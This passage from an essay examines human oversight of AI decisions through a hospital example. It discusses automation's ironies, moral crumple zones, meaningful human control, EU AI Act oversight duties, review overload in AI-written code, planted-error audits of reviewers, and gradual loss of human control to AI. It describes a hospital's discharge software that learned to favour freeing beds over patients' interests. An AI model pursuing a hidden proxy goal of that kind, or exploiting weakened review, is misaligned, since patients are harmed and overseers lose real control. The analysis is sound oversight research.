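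Bainbridge calls the monitor's job "an impossible task". If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a human probably can't judge which of those decisions to accept.

"Impossible" is too strong for much of the doctor's work, because checking a claim can be far easier than producing it. She may need only a minute to confirm that a scan is three weeks old, even if she could never have summarised four hundred pages in two minutes. Reading drafts is also more active than watching a dial, though it may start to feel just as passive by the hundredth draft if the previous 99 were fine.

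Bainbridge recommends having computers make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when this is less efficient. She also thinks the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A hospital will be tempted to cut training as its AI assistant improves. Bainbridge observes that the public won't accept high-risk systems with no human component, which gives organisations a motive to keep a person involved whether or not that person can help.

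### The moral crumple zone

When a system under human oversight fails, the nearest human operator often gets the blame, despite having had only limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the blame and protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers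 had kept the reactor running for weeks while a clogged pipe caused trouble.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that people blamed them out of proportion to their control. The same may be true of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Her job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and she faced possible criminal charges.

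After a death in intensive care, investigators would find the doctor's signature on the draft. She may deserve the blame if she had an hour to consider it and could see the scan. But if she had two minutes and no way to see the scan, the hospital has used her to fill a responsibility gap, and whoever decided that two minutes was enough is more to blame. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

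### Tracking and tracing

The standard of meaningful human control came out of the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, since that describes even a person whose task is to push a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that this human must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. The "system" here includes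 the people and rules around the software.

We can apply both conditions to the doctor's morning list, which someone has secretly tuned to free beds. If a new scan improves the stroke patient's outlook, or his daughter remembers that he later changed his mind about nursing homes, the line under his name should change. If it still reads "poor outlook", the list is tracking the hospital's wish for beds instead of reasons that matter more. The hospital could test this by changing one fact in a copy of his record and rerunning the software.

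The tracing condition also fails. The doctor doesn't know about the tuning. The manager set the goal of shorter stays but doesn't know what the software learned to do to meet it, and the engineers understand the software but don't consider themselves responsible for patients. Declaring the doctor responsible wouldn't satisfy the condition. Kozlovski says the same about the Uber crash, where arbitrarily naming the safety driver responsible would not have been enough because she would also have needed suitable training and a practical way to act on her responsibility. The hospital manager could satisfy the condition by learning how the list ranks patients, testing the list, gaining the power to change it, and agreeing to answer for it.

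Neither condition requires a human to review every decision. A well-tested system with a responsible manager could meet both even if nobody read the individual drafts. A hospital where a doctor signs everything could still fail both. The conditions therefore fit a human who sets the standards and answers for the result better than one who judges each case.

The main difficulty with tracking is deciding what to track. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, notes that someone must first establish whose moral reasons are relevant, and which ones. Kozlovski adds that even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not favour a single answer. An assistant could take full account of the daughter's memory and the son's hope and still find no stronger case for stopping than for continuing. If it recommends stopping anyway, the doctor can't use those reasons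 to explain the choice. It would be better for the assistant to flag such cases and make no recommendation.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

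Article 14 also requires a design that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. This applies especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output, so awareness alone may not do much. Article 14 does not require hospitals to measure how many bad recommendations their doctors catch.

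Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two articles cover most of what the doctor needs, but they don't specify how much time she should have for each draft or protect her from a manager who dislikes objections.

These duties don't apply yet. Lazaros and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the Act now mandates human oversight for high-risk uses, but the first of these duties weren't due to start until that August. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have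 their own EU safety rules. Which date applies to the doctor's assistant, if either does, depends on how the law classifies it.

### When there is too much to review

Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to make 2,000 decisions a day and wants a human to spend three minutes on each. That is 100 hours of review every day. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a shift, the group needs 17 reviewers. Four reviewers could spend only 43 seconds on each decision.

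AI companies already produce work on a scale that raises this problem. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to a company publication quoted in *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026). This figure is the company's own count, and we can't convert it into hours of review because it is a share rather than an amount. It also doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

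*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that question, from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

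The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Applying the human percentages to the growth in volume gives roughly the following picture:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
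| No human review | 11 | 99 |

So people were commenting on more changes than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

Too much work of every kind seems to explain this better than blind trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same person in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval, so reviewers seem to have been fairly careful with AI's work when they got to it. These comparisons are only correlational, since the changes labelled as AI-written may differ in kind from the others.

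The code didn't obviously get worse. The company reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost human review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers worked well. But these measures can miss serious defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and the data come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

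Wider evidence is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations and finds that humans typically reviewed AI-written pull requests at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than other pull requests. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell. *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers open-source projects and reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

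The obvious response is to use AI to review AI's work. In a survey of 2,590 developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty in keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has gone further and explicitly ruled out human code review in its instructions to its AI agents.

A hospital group could instead spend its 100 hours on the 200 decisions that matter most, with half an hour for each and none for the other 1,800. This would help the man on the ventilator, but someone has to choose the 200. If the AI chooses them, the reviewers need to check a random sample of the rest, or they will never find the serious decisions it classed as trivial.

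### Measuring oversight with planted errors

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the drafts they review. It might take 50 sound drafts, change each to rely on an outdated scan or another patient's blood test, and mix them in with unaltered drafts. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, their catch rate is 60%.

The true rate could be rather different, because 50 errors is a small sample. The usual approximate 95% interval is

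0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50)

which runs from about 46% to 74%. The hospital therefore couldn't tell whether its reviewers miss a quarter of such errors or more than half. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 370 planted errors. With 17 reviewers, the original 50 come to about three each, which is far too few to judge any individual.

Even a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch is useful. If a hospital's AI makes 20 serious errors among its 2,000 decisions each day, reviewers who catch 60% of them will miss eight. The hospital can then judge whether eight a day is tolerable, which it couldn't do if it knew only that a human had signed off on every decision. It must also count how often reviewers reject sound decisions, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error, and wrongful overrides can cancel the benefit of catching real errors.

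Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Planting all 50 errors in one day's work would more than triple that day's serious errors. Planting two a day for 25 days would hardly be noticeable, and the hospital could tell reviewers that the tests happen without telling them when. It must also withdraw every planted error before anyone treats a patient based on it.

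A high catch rate shows only that reviewers notice the kinds of error the hospital thought to plant, and real errors may be subtler. Planting an error also requires a known right answer. The hospital can delete a patient's written refusal of treatment from the draft and see whether anyone notices, but it can't plant a draft that gives the patient's old remark slightly too much weight, because there is no agreed correct weight. The test therefore measures verification competence well but barely measures preference-setting.

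### Losing control without deciding to

Even a hospital that measures oversight might give it up by degrees. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When AI does a task well, people have a good reason to give it a slightly larger one.
2. As they hand over more, they review a smaller share of the work and understand less of it.
3. This makes it harder for them to refuse the next handover or reverse the last.
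4. So people can lose control to AI without ever deciding to yield it.

Estep offers a version of this called instrumental succession. An older theory held that an AI with a fixed goal would protect and improve itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Estep doubts that today's language models have such a goal. But the companies that run them already protect them from interference, improve them and secure money and computing power for them, for ordinary business reasons. On this account, humans do for AI what the older theory expected it to do for itself, and this could gradually, and possibly completely, transfer agency to AI.

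One objection is that people can control work they don't do themselves. An architect can control a building without drawing any of the plans, and Anthropic's 80% figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. This objection is good as long as the architect can still read the plans, but it weakens as people review less of the work and lose the skill to judge it.

People can take tasks back, but this gets harder with each handover. The hospital could switch off its assistant, but by then it may have arranged its staffing around it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, restoring the old share of pull requests with human comments would have meant commenting on nearly twice as many or proposing far fewer. A manager with a target to meet is unlikely to choose either.

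The company's chief technology officer set the target by email, and the company later began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. People could have questioned either step, so it is also misleading to suggest that nobody decides anything. The argument is much more convincing as a warning that nobody may consider the combined effect of these steps than as a forecast of a complete transfer of control to AI. The Anthropic publication that Estep quotes says that AI that designs its own successor without help doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable.

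Estep recommends, among other things, that humans continue to merge with AI as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. This would be a poor way to preserve oversight, because the doctor would lose her independent view. A hospital could instead decide in advance what share of decisions humans must review and what share of errors they must catch, and give the assistant no new tasks while either figure is too low. Anyone who wanted to hand over more tasks during that time would then have to lower the standard openly.
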